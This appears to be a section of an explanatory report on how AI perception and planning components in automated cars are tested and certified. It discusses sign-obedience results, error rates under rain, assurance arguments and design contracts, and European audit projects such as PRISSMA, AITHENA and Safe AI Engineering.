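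These correlations come from only nine planners. Five are versions of the same simple car-following model, and six never succeeded with a routing sign. The correlations are enough to show that a good driving score does not guarantee obedience, but their exact values could change a lot with other planners.

Training with examples of correct behaviour raised one planner's success rate from 5.9% to 72.3%. To check that it was using the signs, Smirnova and colleagues hid the type of each sign in 580 scenes and left the rest unchanged. Success fell from 72.8% to 15.4%. Unlike the Grad-CAM check, this test could have shown that the planner did not depend on the sign type. It did show this at pedestrian crossings, where the planner obeyed the rule every time without the sign type because the road markings and pedestrians gave it enough information.

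The trained planner obeyed the sign in 96.6% of runs. If a recogniser misread 0.5% of signs and every misreading led to a violation, obedience would fall only to about 96.1%. With the 21% error rate from the rain test, it would fall to about 76%. Engineers could replace these rough estimates by feeding a recogniser's actual errors into the simulation, which would also help them estimate b and h in the risk formula.

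### From a verdict to an assurance argument

A recogniser that fails a test may still be allowed on the road. In an assurance argument, the manufacturer divides a claim such as "the car obeys stop signs" into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. If the recogniser fails in heavy rain, the manufacturer can retrain it or restrict the function to lighter rain. If it restricts the function, it must also test the new claim that the car detects heavy rain in time.

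Suppose heavy rain makes up 1% of driving, the recogniser misses 21% of stop signs in it, and a rain sensor fails to detect 2% of heavy rain. Without the sensor, heavy rain alone contributes a miss rate of 0.21%, about four times the limit of 0.05%. If the function switches off whenever the sensor detects heavy rain, the contribution falls to 0.0042%, which leaves most of the limit for other conditions. The argument still has to cover what the car does then, since stopping on a motorway is also dangerous.

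Engineers can keep such dependencies visible by writing them as design contracts, an approach that Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes for a German research project. A contract states what a component guarantees and under which assumptions. The recogniser might guarantee a miss rate below 0.05%, assuming that rainfall does not exceed a stated limit. The rain sensor must then guarantee that assumption. If a later test shows that the sensor reacts too slowly, engineers can see at once which guarantee is no longer supported.

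Fernández Llorca and colleagues want audits to validate the model's design and to test its robustness and its defences within the larger system. For methods with formal guarantees, auditors should also check that the guarantee fits the application. The 2023 trial tested a classifier without a detector, a tracker or a car, so it did not cover the larger system.

The manufacturer writes the safety argument and chooses its assumptions, so a skilful writer could make a poor system look safe. Fixed tests are less open to this, but manufacturers can tune a system to pass them. The French project PRISSMA combines the two by calling for documentation from the manufacturer, showing that the AI poses no unreasonable risk, in addition to regulatory tests. Régnier and colleagues also let the evaluators run their own simulated tests, using software that differs from the manufacturer's or has independent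 certification. This makes the verdict less likely to depend on a convenient choice of scenarios or a software bug.

### What followed the 2023 trial

The German partners started a second project, AIMobilityAudit, to develop concrete test criteria for AI in automated driving. B2B Cyber Security reported that ZF would carry out the project for BSI by September 2024, with TÜViT as a partner. BSI calls the earlier project a first step towards a technical guideline. Its overview page describes the situation in early 2023 and lists no results from AIMobilityAudit.

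The PRISSMA requirements on uncertainty go further than the published trial. Suppliers must provide a confidence index with each output and document how they calculate it, how well it should perform and how to interpret its values. For robustness, they must analyse the effects of small input changes and attacks, as well as performance at the limits of the operational design domain. Experts must be able to interpret the outputs. If a supplier refuses every form of audit, the manufacturer is not allowed to use the component. None of these rules for AI components sets a pass mark, so an auditor would still have to choose one for each vehicle.

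The EU project AITHENA tested perception systems and published its conclusions in October 2025. Wijbenga and colleagues report that models with high benchmark scores became significantly worse in bad weather or when sensors were misaligned. They also found that a car can calculate saliency maps and uncertainty while driving, with a little extra computation. They recommend that certification require tests under a defined set of adverse conditions, and that cars record uncertainty and explanations for use after an accident. The report gives no error rates for these perception results, so they are more useful for choosing tests than for setting a particular threshold.

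Safe AI Engineering is the largest of the current efforts, with 24 partners, including ZF and Mercedes-Benz, and a budget of 34.5 million euros. It runs from March 2025 to February 2028 and uses pedestrian detection as its example, in three use cases of increasing complexity. Fraunhofer IKS is working on a way to calculate how far each design contract is fulfilled and how much confidence to place in the whole argument. The project description lists methods and aims but no results yet.
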